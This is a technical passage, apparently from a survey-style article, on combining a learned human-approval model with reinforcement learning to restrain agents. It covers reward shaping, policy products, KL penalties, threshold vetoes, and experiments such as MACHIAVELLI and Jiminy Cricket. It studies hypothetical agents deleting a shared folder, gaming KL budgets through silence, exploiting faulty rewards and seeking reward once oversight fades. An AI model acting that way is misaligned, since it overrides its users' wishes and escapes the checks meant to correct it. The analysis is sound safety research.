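Suppose a spot near the goal has a potential of 5, a spot further away has 2, and γ = 1. The agent gains 3 by riding closer and loses 3 by riding back, so a loop earns nothing. Over T steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the conditions under which the final potential vanishes. In an endless task, discounting shrinks it to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can set the potential of every end state to zero. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. Every action value in a state s therefore drops by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

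Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy, apart from a rescaling of the original reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, then showed that potential-based rewards have the same effect as starting every Q(s,a) higher by Φ(s) and adding no reward. The potential is in effect a first guess, which the agent corrects with experience. The equivalence holds for the usual rules for choosing actions, which depend only on differences between action values.

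This makes potential-based shaping useless as a restraint. If deleting the shared folder is the best action under the task reward, it remains the best action after adding any potential-based shaping term.

Approval also fits the method awkwardly, because Ĥ scores actions and Φ scores situations. Later researchers allowed potentials for actions, Φ(s,a), but then each action's value drops by a different amount, and the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back when it chooses. Q augmentation turns out to do exactly this. Putting Q + λĤ into Sarsa's update gives the error term

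r + λ[γĤ(s′,a′) − Ĥ(s,a)] + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

which is the error for a potential-based reward with Φ = λĤ, and the agent adds λĤ back at the moment of choice. Knox and Stone point out the equivalence, which holds when there are finitely many situations and actions and the agent's choices depend only on differences in value.

Q augmentation therefore loses its effect even when λ stays constant. In the running example, the learned Q for asking falls from 6 to 6 − 0.95λ, so the sum Q + λĤ returns to 6. The sum for deleting the shared folder likewise returns to 10, so the agent goes back to deleting it.

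If the approval model keeps learning, the potential changes during training. According to Bahrpeyma, the potentials still cancel if each reward uses the potential of the situation the agent left, calculated when it left, and the potential of the next situation, calculated when it arrived. They do not cancel if a program stores old experience and later recalculates only the potential of the next situation with a newer model.

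### The mountain car and cart pole experiments

Knox and Stone tested which method helps a learner most. In their 2010 paper they used the car task, in which the agent loses one point for every time step until the car reaches the top of the hill. They took two approval models from the nineteen people who had trained cars, one that performed near the middle and one that performed best. They tested each method with each model in at least 30 runs of 500 attempts at the hill. A method succeeded if it earned more reward than both plain Sarsa and Ĥ on its own, either over the whole run or over the last 100 attempts.

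They tested eight methods, four of which were the forms in the table above. The other four were giving Ĥ to the learner as an extra input, training Q to imitate Ĥ before learning began, adding an action that means "take the action with the highest Ĥ", and using the highest Ĥ available in a situation as that situation's potential.

Action biasing collected the most reward over the run with both models and roughly tied for the best final performance. Control sharing came next, and only these two methods collected more over the run than the best trainer's model did alone. The extra input and the extra action did worst overall. Potential-based shaping had the least effect, which suggested to Knox and Stone that approval contains information about which action is better in a situation but little about which situations are better. They acknowledged that trainers might have adapted their feedback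 to a program that did not use the second kind of information.

The benefit went beyond faster early learning. When Knox and Stone ran plain Sarsa for 1,000 attempts, it still finished behind almost all of the methods that had beaten it after 500.

However, the starting values of Q made a large difference. Plain Sarsa did best when every Q started at zero, because zero is higher than any real return in this task, which leads the agent to try every action and learn which are worse. Starting at zero hurt performance when approval was added, because the agent tried the approved actions first and their values fell, so the actions that Ĥ rated poorly soon looked better. Most methods did better when Q started at about −120, roughly what a good policy earns.

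In 2012 Knox and Stone retested the four main forms on the car task, with at least 40 runs of 500 attempts and models from two trainers. They also added cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Those runs had 150 attempts each and used a single model that one of the two researchers had trained. Knox and Stone also set a stricter standard, under which a method succeeded fully only if it beat both plain Sarsa and Ĥ alone on both total and final reward.

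Action biasing and control sharing met all four criteria on both tasks. Q augmentation met them on cart pole but earned significantly less reward than the other two methods. Reward shaping improved on Sarsa in the car task but made no significant difference on cart pole, even at the best weight tested. Knox and Stone concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it altered the learning update.

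Their explanation is that people mainly help a learner by showing it what to try. Reward shaping does this indirectly, since the agent must try an approved action by chance before it can receive the extra reward. Action biasing steers the agent towards approved actions from the start and lets it learn accurate values from the outcomes.

Behboudian and colleagues found something similar when they examined an earlier method that turned any advice into a potential for actions and learned that potential while the agent was learning the task. They proved that the agent has to add back the current potential, not the initial one, when choosing an action. The method's inventors had believed this was unnecessary if the potential started at zero. On a grid of four squares, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal, the original method did not settle on the shortest route in any of 50 runs.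 The corrected method did, but when the advice was good it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

Their replacement leaves the reward unchanged and adds the advice when the agent chooses an action, with a weight that shrinks to zero. The agent found the shortest route despite bad advice, and good advice sped up learning on a larger grid and on cart pole. Unlike action biasing, the method adds up the advice the agent expects over future steps. A term of this kind would have steered the agent away from the administrator login, even though people minded only the deletion. The test favoured the method in one respect, because the best-performing settings on the small grid faded bad advice over 5 attempts and good advice over 50, and a real designer would not know in advance which kind of advice it was.

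These are small simulated tasks, and the researchers compared methods at the best of several weights. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) caution in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that the advantage of guiding choice may hold only when people make few errors and have enough influence over the agent. They built an agent that learns which of the four forms to use from the reward each one brings, and report that it did better than any single form in Pac-Man and cart pole. It can only be as good as that reward, though, so it would learn to drop a form that made it give up reward for approval.

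### Why a restraint must not fade

In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone made approval fade by multiplying its weight by 0.98 after every attempt in reward shaping and action biasing. In control sharing, they did the same to the probability p. Suppose the agent in the disk-space example follows this schedule, starting with λ = 10. It asks first on each of the first 41 jobs. On the 42nd, the weight has dropped below 4.4, and the agent deletes the shared folder.

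That would count as a success for Knox and Stone, who wanted approval only to speed up learning. Their experiments therefore measure task reward, which an effective restraint should sometimes reduce. The results are good evidence about how to teach an agent faster, but they do not show which way of using approval would best keep an agent from doing something that would increase its reward.

For that purpose, the mathematics is more informative than the scores. Potential-based shaping and Q augmentation are unsuitable because learning cancels their effect. Reward shaping and action biasing work as lasting restraints if λ stays high. Reward shaping lets the agent plan around disapproval several steps ahead, but it requires retraining whenever λ changes, and the agent can accumulate approval in unintended ways. Action biasing keeps predicted approval separate from task value, so a designer can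 change λ at any time and see how much task value the agent gives up each time it refuses an action. However, it relies more on Ĥ to account for an action's later consequences.

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) applies reward shaping to rewards that are wrong. The agent first trains on the original reward alone. Users then comment on its behaviour, a model learns to predict their feedback, and the agent trains again on

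r + λ × predicted feedback on the last few steps

and the cycle repeats. The model scores a short stretch of behaviour instead of a single action, so it can represent an objection to a pattern such as going round in circles.

Errors in the model also enter the reward. *FRESH* (2020) limits their effect by adding a bonus only when an action matches the model's top choice and the model's confidence is above a set level. A safety designer would need the reverse rule for penalties, because an agent that ignores uncertain disapproval is free to act in cases where nobody knows what people would think.

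### A verifiable penalty for language-model agents

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, train language-model agents with an additive penalty, but use a program of fixed rules instead of an approval model. The agent earns a reward for completing the task. At each step, the program subtracts λ if the agent's action breaks a rule, such as a ban on destructive commands, and adds a credit if the action carries out a required precaution. The penalty applies to the part of the model's output that contains the offending action, so training makes that action less likely in that situation.

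Language models are commonly trained by having them attempt the same task several times and learn from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing. The penalty also helps here, because it gives a destructive failure a lower reward than a careful one.

Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, where agents run real commands on a computer system, with a small model of four billion parameters. They trained it five times with the penalty and five times without:

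| Average over five training runs | With penalty | Task reward only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of tasks completed | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Violations per task | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per task | about 13 | about 4 |

Harmful actions fell by a factor of almost six. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not simply become passive. The difference in task success is well within the variation between runs, but both success rates are so low that the test provides little evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success. Li and Shi report that on simpler simulated tasks, violations fell to nearly zero and success stayed high.

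The penalty worked only with a task reward. When Li and Shi trained on the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run, because the surest way to avoid penalties is to do nothing. They call this the inaction trap. An approval model can reduce this problem by giving inaction a mediocre score, such as the 0.70 in the running example.

They also found, as Knox and Stone had with reward shaping, that a reward cannot reinforce an action the agent never tries. In one task the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. It never did so by chance, and every method based on rewards alone failed completely. After one demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new test case.

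These results show how well a penalty can work when its signal is accurate. A learned Ĥ would cover objections that nobody can write as rules, but it would also make mistakes that training could exploit. Li and Shi advise against a learned judge of compliance because it "simply moves the gaming problem into the judge itself".

Li and Shi also fade out the rule-based rewards and penalties once the agent reliably complies. They describe their rules as neutral, meaning that breaking one does not decide whether the task succeeds, and the habit of following them may well last if breaking them gains nothing. But they also say that breaking such rules often increases apparent success. Where it does, an agent that keeps training on task reward after the penalties end has an incentive to start breaking the rules again.

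## Combining approval and the agent's policy as probabilities

A designer who adds Ĥ to Q must decide how much reward a point of approval is worth. Probabilities already share a scale. If the agent's policy and a second policy based on the approval model each give every available action a probability, the designer can average or multiply the two probabilities for each action.

### Averages and products

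The usual way to turn action values into probabilities is the softmax function:

π_Q(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/η) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/η)

A low temperature η puts nearly all the probability on the action with the highest value, and a high one spreads it out. The simplest approval policy makes each action's probability proportional to its approval score:

π_H(a) = Ĥ(s,a) / Σ_b Ĥ(s,b)

The two combinations are

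average: π(a) = (1−α) π_Q(a) + α π_H(a)

product: π(a) ∝ π_Q(a) × π_H(a)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the designer still has to rescale the products to sum to one.

Averaging the two policies means that, for each action, the agent follows the approval policy with probability α and its own policy otherwise. An action therefore keeps at least (1−α) of its original probability, however low its approval. Control sharing is the case of averaging where each policy always picks its own top action. Multiplying the two probabilities sets no such minimum, because a near-zero approval probability makes the product near zero.

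In the disk-space example, η = 2 and α = 0.5 give these probabilities:

| Action | Agent's policy | Approval policy | Average | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: delete a shared folder | 66% | 2% | 34% | 15% |
| B: delete files over a year old | 24% | 19% | 22% | 45% |
| C: list large files and ask | 9% | 45% | 27% | 39% |
| D: do nothing | 0.4% | 33% | 17% | 1.4% |

Under the average, the agent is still most likely to delete the shared folder. It also does nothing 17% of the time, because doing nothing is harmless and half of the averaged policy ignores the task. The product favours actions that do reasonably well on both value and approval. At these settings, it has a higher mean value than the average (7.4 against 6.8) and a higher mean approval (0.57 against 0.48).

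With the product, the agent still deletes the folder 15% of the time, since an approval of 0.05 is low but not negligible. If the approval model scored that action at 0.001, the agent would delete the folder about 0.4% of the time with the product and 33% with the average. To get below 1% by averaging, the designer would need an α above 0.98, which would leave the agent's own objective with almost no influence on its choices.

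The difference comes from the direction in which each form measures KL divergence. The average is the policy π that minimises

(1−α) KL(π_Q ‖ π) + α KL(π_H ‖ π)

This sum is infinite if π never takes an action that one of the original policies sometimes takes, so the compromise has to keep everything that either policy does. Swapping the order inside each divergence gives

(1−α) KL(π ‖ π_Q) + α KL(π ‖ π_H)

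and the policy that minimises this is a weighted product, π_Q^(1−α) × π_H^α, rescaled. Now the sum is infinite if π takes an action that either original policy never takes, so the compromise has to drop everything that either one rules out.

If the approval model wrongly gives a good action a score of exactly zero, no action value can raise that action's probability above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes the same property in RLHF, where a response that the earlier model could never produce stays impossible. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), which keeps an agent close to a policy known to be safe, smooths that policy so that every probability is above zero and the divergence stays finite.

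### Deriving the product from a KL penalty

A designer can also arrive at the product by treating approval as a regulariser. Suppose the agent should earn as much value as possible but pay for departing from the approval policy. It then maximises

Σ_a π(a) Q(s,a) − η Σ_a π(a) ln[π(a) / π_H(a)]

where the second sum is KL(π ‖ π_H). Moving Q inside the logarithm turns this into

−η Σ_a π(a) ln[π(a) / (π_H(a) exp(Q(s,a)/η))]

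Let Z be the sum of π_H(a) exp(Q(s,a)/η) over all actions, and define

π*(a) = π_H(a) exp(Q(s,a)/η) / Z

The objective is then η ln Z − η KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the product of the approval policy and the agent's softmax policy.

The algebra is the same as in RLHF, but with the roles reversed. Approval supplies the reference policy that the agent should stay close to, and the agent's own objective supplies the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret such a policy as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They point out that one of the factors can be a yes or no. For example, multiplying a language model's probabilities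 by 0 for any text that contains a curse word, and by 1 for all other text, removes the cursing and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

Korbak and colleagues also separate the choice of a target policy from the method of reaching it. One method is filtering, which needs no retraining. The agent draws an action from its own policy, keeps it with probability Ĥ(s,a), and otherwise draws again. In the disk-space example, the agent would keep about 22% of its draws, and the kept actions would follow exactly the probabilities in the product column.

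### The running example with a logarithm

Taking the logarithm of π* shows how the product relates to the sums of the previous section:

ln π*(a) = [Q(s,a) + η ln Ĥ(s,a)] / η + a constant

Multiplying by approval thus amounts to adding the logarithm of approval to the action value. In this formula η sets both the randomness of the policy and the weight of approval. Raising Ĥ to the power λ/η before multiplying separates them, and an agent that always takes the likeliest action then follows the rule

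choice = argmaxₐ [Q(s,a) + λ ln Ĥ(s,a)]

The scores in the running example are:

| Action | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: delete a shared folder | 8.50 | 7.00 | 4.01 | 1.01 |
| B: delete files over a year old | 7.54 | 7.08 | 6.17 | 5.25 |
| C: list large files and ask | 5.97 | 5.95 | 5.90 | 5.85 |
| D: do nothing | −0.18 | −0.36 | −0.71 | −1.07 |

B, which no weight could select under the plain sum, now wins over a wide range. An action b with higher approval overtakes an action a with higher value when

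λ > [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] / ln[Ĥ(s,b) / Ĥ(s,a)]

B overtakes A at 2 / ln 8, or about 0.96, and C overtakes B at 2 / ln 2.375, or about 2.31. Differences in log approval depend on ratios, so moving from A to B, which multiplies approval by 8, raises log approval much more than moving from B to C, which multiplies approval by only 2.375.

The logarithm makes the decision rule sensitive to small errors in low approval scores. If the approval model scored A at 0.15 instead of 0.05, the agent would still delete the shared folder unless λ exceeded 2.04. Under the plain sum, the same error raises the break-even weight only from 4.4 to 5.0. A designer who uses the logarithm therefore needs good calibration for actions that people nearly always reject, and examples of those are usually scarce.

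The rule depends only on the ratios between the actions' approval values, so it also cannot detect when every option is bad. If all four actions had an approval of 0.001, the agent would choose exactly as if all four had an approval of 1. The agent needs a separate way to stop or ask.

### Advise

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, used the product to help an agent learn from a person who labels its actions "right" or "wrong". Their algorithm, Advise, treats each label as evidence about which action is best. Let c be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. Before any labels, the odds that the action is best are even. Each "right" multiplies the odds by c/(1−c) and each "wrong" divides them by the same amount, which gives

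P(a is best) = c^Δ / (c^Δ + (1−c)^Δ)

With c = 0.8, one net "right" gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. With c = 0.55, it takes seven net "rights" to reach 0.80.

This version looks at each action alone. Griffith and colleagues assumed in their experiments that every situation has just one best action, in which case evidence for one action is evidence against the rest:

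π_F(a) ∝ c^Δ(a) × (1−c)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The agent's own policy is also a set of probabilities that each action is best. The agent keeps a probability distribution for every action value instead of a single estimate, draws many samples from these distributions, and counts how often each action has the highest value. Advise multiplies the two policies, which is the correct way to combine independent sources under Bayes' rule.

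Griffith and colleagues presented this as an alternative to turning feedback into rewards or values. Bahrpeyma accordingly classes Advise as guidance on the policy and not as reward shaping. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels turns them into values anyway. The algebra supports the reviewer, because the formula simplifies to

π_F(a) ∝ exp(Δ(a) × ln[c/(1−c)])

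so Advise adds a weighted count to the logarithm of the agent's policy. What is new is where the weight comes from. It is 1.39 per label when labels are right 80% of the time, 0.20 when they are right 55% of the time and zero when they are random. A designer who can estimate the person's reliability has nothing else to tune.

Griffith and colleagues tested the methods on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. They ran each method 500 times for 300 games and scored it so that 0 matched a learner with no feedback and 1 was the most reward possible. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while action biasing, the next best method, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise scored −0.01 in Pac-Man, about the same as the unaided learner, while control sharing fell to −2.87. Action biasing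 did better than Advise in one intermediate case, scoring 0.25 to 0.13 in Pac-Man when half the actions were labelled and 80% of the labels were correct.

The comparison gives Advise an advantage because the teacher made errors in just the way the formula assumes, and Advise used the true error rate while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. When Griffith and colleagues gave Advise an estimate of 0.55 for a teacher who was right 80% of the time, most of the benefit disappeared. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning, though they warn that overestimates can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare. Stronger evidence for Advise comes from a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 situations, where it still helped but the other methods, with weights chosen for the small game, made almost no difference.

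Multiplication is still the standard way to combine such policies. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024), which replaces the teacher with a language model, describes a weighted version as typical.

Advise has the same weakness as a restraint that fading approval has. The agent grows more certain with experience, while the weight of a fixed set of labels stays the same. Suppose the agent believes that deleting the shared folder earns the most reward, with odds of 10,000 to 1. Three net "wrong" labels at c = 0.8 divide those odds by 64, which leaves them at 156 to 1 in favour of deletion, so the agent still deletes the folder. A lasting restraint needs the λ ln Ĥ form, where the agent's confidence about reward does not weaken the effect of disapproval.

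### Averaging in the MACHIAVELLI games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested averaging on agents that had already been trained. It used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures in which the player picks from a list of actions in each scene. Annotations record which actions involve killing, deception, stealing and other harms. Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten of the thirty test games, favouring those with the widest range of harms, and trained a separate Q-learning agent on each for 50,000 steps with points as its only reward.

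The approval side uses one classifier per type of harm, trained on other games. The classifiers caught 89.6% of harmful actions on average but raised many false alarms. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of harms caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 24.4%. The published figures imply that about 11% of the actions flagged as killing actually involved killing. False alarms matter less here because the method only compares options within a scene, so a classifier that overestimates the harm of every option equally still ranks them correctly.

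The approval policy gives each option a probability proportional to the odds that it is free of the chosen harm. The final policy is the average:

π = (1−α) × softmax(Q) + α × approval policy

Each agent targeted a single harm, such as deception. In the results below, points are a percentage of those available, and the other two columns are percentages of the figures for an agent that chooses at random. For the averaged agents, those two columns average over agents with different targets.

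| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 163.7 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| Average, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 |
| Average, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Average, α = 1.0 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 103.6 | 101.0 |
| Language model told to be good | 12.4 | 97.0 | 99.4 |
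| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 |
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The artificial conscience, developed by the benchmark's creators, lowers an action's value during training if a classifier flags the action as harmful. The oracle uses the annotations to avoid the target harm as far as the game allows. The language model is Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, which was already old in 2025, so those two rows are weak evidence about current agents.

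Mujtaba and colleagues stress that at α = 0.5 violations fell by 62 points and power-seeking by 67, and conclude that their method beats the alternatives on ethical behaviour. But averaging at α = 0.5 also removes most of what the agent gained from training. A random agent has a game score of 12.0, the agent trained on game score gets 17.7 more, and averaging loses about 80% of that lead. The averaged agent therefore scores a little better than a random agent and breaks the rules as often. The artificial conscience achieves 91% of the same reduction in violations and loses only 11% of the lead. At α = 0.2 the averaged agent matches the conscience on violations, but its game score is 8.5 lower.

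Mujtaba and colleagues also applied averaging to the agents that already had a conscience. At α = 0.2, this lowered violations from 105.7 to 104.0 and points from 27.7 to 18.3.

A small α probably reduces the agent's reward so much for two reasons. The games reward long plans, and at α = 0.2 an agent has only an 11% chance of taking ten steps without the approval policy choosing any of them. Most scenes also contain no killing or trespassing, yet the approval policy still chooses a fifth of the actions in them, based on small and meaningless differences between scores. Mujtaba and colleagues did not test a product, but one with Ĥ set to the probability that an action is harmless would barely change the agent's choices in those scenes, since every option would have a score near 1.

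Averaging looks better on the harm it targets. Steering agents away from deception reduced their deception score from 142 to 79 at α = 0.5 and 65 at α = 1.0, compared with 98 for the artificial conscience. The killing score fell from 162 to 101 and 50 at the same values of α, compared with 102 for the artificial conscience. Results for physical harm are unclear because the paper gives 85 in one table and 104 in another for the same α. The killing scores of agents trained on points also varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 190 around the mean of 162, so a few violent games account for much of the apparent improvement.

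An approval model that covers only some kinds of harm can push an agent towards the others. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the games' alternative to violence.

The practical advantage of averaging is that it works on a finished agent and a designer can change α at any time, but so can anyone else with access. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the sign of the classifiers at α = 0.8, the deception score of agents with an artificial conscience rose from 98 to 162 and their killing score rose from 102 to 163. These scores were about as bad as those of agents without one.

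### Whether closeness to a learned policy restrains a capable agent

The KL derivation assumes that staying close to the approval policy keeps the agent safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption fails when the reference policy is only a learned prediction of what trusted people would do. They criticise the KL penalty used to train language models, but their argument applies to any learned reference policy.

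The KL penalty for an agent that is certain to take an action is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the reference policy gives that action. If the reference is the true policy of trusted people, the penalty is infinite for an action they would never take. A model that has only learned to predict those people can't rule the action out, especially in a new situation. If it gives the action a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is only 6.9. Training doesn't correct this, because it mainly penalises the model for giving low probability to things people do, and hardly at all for leaving a little probability on things they never do.

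Cohen and colleagues prove a strong version of this for an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of people's behaviour and favours short ones. For any program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues maximum reward, so past data can't distinguish the two. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the predictor has to give the second program about a millionth of the weight of the first. Once the event occurs, an agent can follow the reward-seeking program for a one-off penalty of about 14 nats, however long it acts and however well the trusted people behaved. More training data helps only by including simple events that were previously unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues show that these run out extraordinarily slowly.

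Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from the original model over the conversation was limited to either 10 or 20. Under both limits, agents learned to say little or nothing, because the student tends to respond to silence with silence, and an empty reply earns a safe, middling score of 0.5. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, after which silence was the natural continuation. A limit of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real teachers would keep answering a troubled student with silence. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model above the agent with a limit of 20 in 89% of comparisons.

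The experiment shows that a small KL budget can allow a large and lasting change in behaviour. It does not show the agent seizing control of its own reward, which is the dangerous part of the theory, and Cohen and colleagues say the systems they used were too weak for that. The theory also assumes a predictor that considers every program, which no real predictor does.

Averaging fares worse in their analysis. They show that under a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from one set of actions to another, only the highest-value actions become more likely, even when the reference is perfect. Averaging an approval policy with an agent that always takes its top action has this effect.

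The rule Q + λ ln Ĥ gives each action a penalty of λ ln(1/Ĥ). At λ = 2, an approval of 0.001 carries a penalty of 13.8, which is more than any action in the disk-space example is worth. An unfamiliar plan might get an approval of 0.05 only because the model's training data contained nothing like it, and its penalty would then be only 6. An agent capable enough to find a plan worth 30 would choose it despite either penalty.

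Some replies accept the argument but question how much to rely on imitation. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another comment defends imitation, arguing that if people can extend their past judgements of reward to a new situation, they can probably extend their sense of normal behaviour too. A reply holds that judgements of reward extend further, since people can sensibly reward an agent for curing malaria even if they would not have taken any of the steps themselves. Cohen and colleagues concede that a tight limit could hold back a system of superhuman ability. An approval model has some advantage here over a model of what people do, since people can approve of steps they would never have thought of.

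Others think the KL penalty measures the wrong thing. A participant in *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, another LessWrong discussion, suspects that it keeps a model's sentences natural but hardly affects its long-term plans. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the situations the two policies reach and the actions they take there, and replaces KL with χ² divergence, which depends on the ratio of the probabilities rather than its logarithm. The penalty for making a one-in-a-thousand action certain is then 999 instead of 6.9. In the paper's experiments, this method prevented agents from exploiting a faulty reward and still let them improve on the reference policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) also did better than a KL penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They steered training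 towards policies whose reward barely changes when the policy is slightly altered, and found that reward models are more accurate for such policies.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. It studies training in which an automatic checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, and proves that no method using only the checker's verdicts and the policy can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking fewer right ones. This includes KL penalties, which limit how far a policy moves regardless of direction. The paper proposes auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness. Human judgements of an agent's actions could supply the same kind of outside information if people notice the errors that the reward misses.

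Cohen and colleagues' solution is a pessimistic predictor. It keeps every model of the trusted people that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. If the true model is among them, an agent that stays close to the predictor stays at least as close to what the people would actually do. When the models disagree, the predictor's probabilities sum to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. The rate of these requests falls towards zero over time, but nobody knows how to compute such a predictor efficiently.

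Simpler methods follow the same idea. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent consults a mentor whenever its situation is too unlike those it has asked about before. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws an output from the average of several models. It then takes the probability each model gives that output, and accepts the output with a probability equal to the mean of the lowest few divided by the mean of all of them. An output that is likely under one model but nearly impossible under the others is almost never accepted, and after a set number of rejected draws the system gives no answer. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using a small group of models where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models may overlook the same possibility.

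## Using approval as a veto, a threshold or a constraint

When a designer adds approval to value, or multiplies the two as probabilities, a large enough gain in value can outweigh strong disapproval. To prevent this, the designer can set a minimum level of approval and either subtract a large penalty from the score of any action below it or forbid such actions. The designer can also limit the expected amount of disapproval or rank approval above the task. These rules often choose the same action, but they behave very differently when no available action is acceptable.

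### A fixed penalty below a threshold

The penalty rule is

choice = argmaxₐ [Q(s,a) − λ × 1(Ĥ(s,a) < τ)]

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In the disk-space example, λ = 10 gives these scores:

| Action | No threshold | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: delete a shared folder | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: delete files over a year old | 8 | 8 | −2 |
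| C: list large files and ask | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent deletes old files at τ = 0.3 and asks first at τ = 0.5. It chooses B at any threshold above 0.05 and no higher than 0.40, although no weight in the plain sum would lead it to do so. A weighted sum keeps rewarding extra approval, so C's 0.95 counts heavily against B's 0.40. With a threshold, approval above τ earns nothing, and the agent takes the most valuable action that passes. But small errors matter when a score is close to the threshold. At τ = 0.39, an error of 0.02 in B's approval score can change the agent's choice, while much larger errors in the other scores make no difference.

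A fixed penalty can still be too small. If deleting the shared folder were worth 19, its score would be 9 and the agent would delete it. A larger λ would prevent this, but it does not help when every action fails the threshold. Suppose τ = 0.5 and the agent can choose only between A and B. Both lose λ, so the agent compares 10 − λ with 8 − λ and deletes the shared folder, however large λ is.

The founding experiment for this rule used Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures, most of them from the 1980s. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had annotators spend six months reading the games' source code, more than 400,000 lines, and marking actions that harm or help anyone, with a severity from 1 to 3. In solutions written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so an agent playing for points has good reason to misbehave.

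In the experiment, one language model proposed commands and a Q-learning agent chose among them. The approval model was RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on everyday moral scenarios. It received only the word "I" followed by the command, and scored how immoral the action was. This score corresponds to 1 − Ĥ. If it passed a threshold, the agent subtracted 10 from the action's value. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 10 because it was large enough to ban the action in practice.

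Each method ran from five starting points in every game. The immorality score below adds up the severity of the harm an agent does to others in one episode.

| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No approval model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned judge, fixed penalty | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Learned judge, penalty proportional to score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Learned judge, lower reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
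| Oracle, fixed penalty | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Oracle, lower reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The learned judge reduced immorality by 39%, though the paper's text also gives 64%, which does not match its own figures. Two games accounted for about half of the reduction, and immorality rose slightly in three others. With the oracle, the same rule removed 96% of the immorality, and the remaining harm came from situations the agent could not avoid. The weak part was therefore the judge, which answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly.

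The threshold also helped. When the agent subtracted 10 times the raw score instead, it behaved worse and made less progress, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to noise in the scores. A proportional penalty might do better with a smaller weight. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for immoral actions was less effective than lowering the values of those actions, even with the oracle. A different judge, trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, missed more harm overall but allowed less of the most severe kind (0.040 per episode, against 0.054).

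Restraint may reduce progress even though the completion rates were almost equal. These agents finished less than 4% of a game, so they seldom reached the points where progress depends on doing harm. The experts who finished the games had an immorality score of 14.12. A more capable agent would probably have to give up more progress to avoid harm.

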